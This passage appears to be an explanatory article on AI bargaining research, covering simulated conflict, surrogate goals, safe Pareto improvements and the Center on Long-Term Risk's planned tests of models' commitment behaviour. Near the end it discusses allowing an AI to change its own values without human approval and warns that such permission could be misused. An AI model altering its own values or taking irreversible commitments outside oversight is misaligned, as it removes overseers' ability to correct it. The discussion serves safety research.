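In a *simulated conflict*, the AIs agree that if bargaining fails, they will simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting a real one. Suppose each AI would lose 5 units in a real war but gain 3 on average from the simulated one. If both have committed to demanding 60 percent, bargaining fails, and the simulation leaves each 8 units better off than a real war would. If their demands are compatible, the agreement changes nothing. Ancient armies that let two champions fight on their behalf did something similar.

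The other way is for an AI to give its successor a *surrogate goal*, something new that the successor cares about slightly more than the AI's original goal. For example, an AI that runs a factory might make its successor care slightly more about a worthless digital token than about the factory. A blackmailer who wants the most effective threat will then threaten to delete the token. The successor should concede as much as it would have to save the factory, but if the blackmailer carries out the threat, the factory keeps running.

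Both methods leave the AIs free to disagree about what is fair. An AI that follows the Nash solution and one that follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution could still make incompatible demands, but they would no longer have to go to war over them. The methods also don't require either side to demand less, which could make it easier to exploit, or to demand more, which could cause more conflicts. This is an advantage over training a firm or a yielding bargainer, because the developer doesn't have to guess how many future opponents will have committed themselves.

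But agents don't automatically have a reason to take part. If conflict becomes less harmful, they may risk it more often. In the example with two AIs, replacing the loss of 5 with a gain of 3 raises the limit on *q* from 10 to 50 percent, so an AI would commit to 60 percent in many cases where it would previously have waited. Its opponent might foresee this and refuse the simulated war. The two AIs might also each insist on a different safe Pareto improvement, which would create a new bargaining problem.

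DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that could reassure an opponent. Under *participation independence*, an AI makes the same demands as it would have made if the opponent hadn't taken part. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the same demands as if it had known in advance that the opponent wouldn't take part. An AI might demand 60 percent whether or not the opponent takes part, but only because it hopes for a simulated war. If it had known that the opponent wouldn't take part, it would have demanded 50 percent. This AI meets participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. Researchers haven't settled whether both are necessary.

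In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues identified conditions under which each agent would choose the same safe Pareto improvement. Under it, no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. The result assumes that the agents commit independently, hold certain beliefs about opponents who refuse to take part, and can verify how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments. Real AIs may not meet these assumptions, particularly if one commits first and announces its commitment to influence the other.

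Even finding a safe Pareto improvement may be difficult. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies agents whose commitments others can verify afterwards. In some settings, an efficient procedure can determine whether such an improvement exists, while in others the problem is computationally hard.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, because an early mistake could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. But if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human. This exception would need careful limits, since an AI could misuse permission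 to change its own values.

The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to test whether models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and whether giving them material about safe Pareto improvements helps. The tests would start with conversations and then move to negotiations between AI agents. DiGiovanni and his colleagues have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given substantial background material. According to the Center's *Summer Update 2026*, it has published a brief report on its first tests of models' willingness to make such commitments and is building a benchmark of how well they understand the alternatives, but a shortage of researchers is limiting the work.
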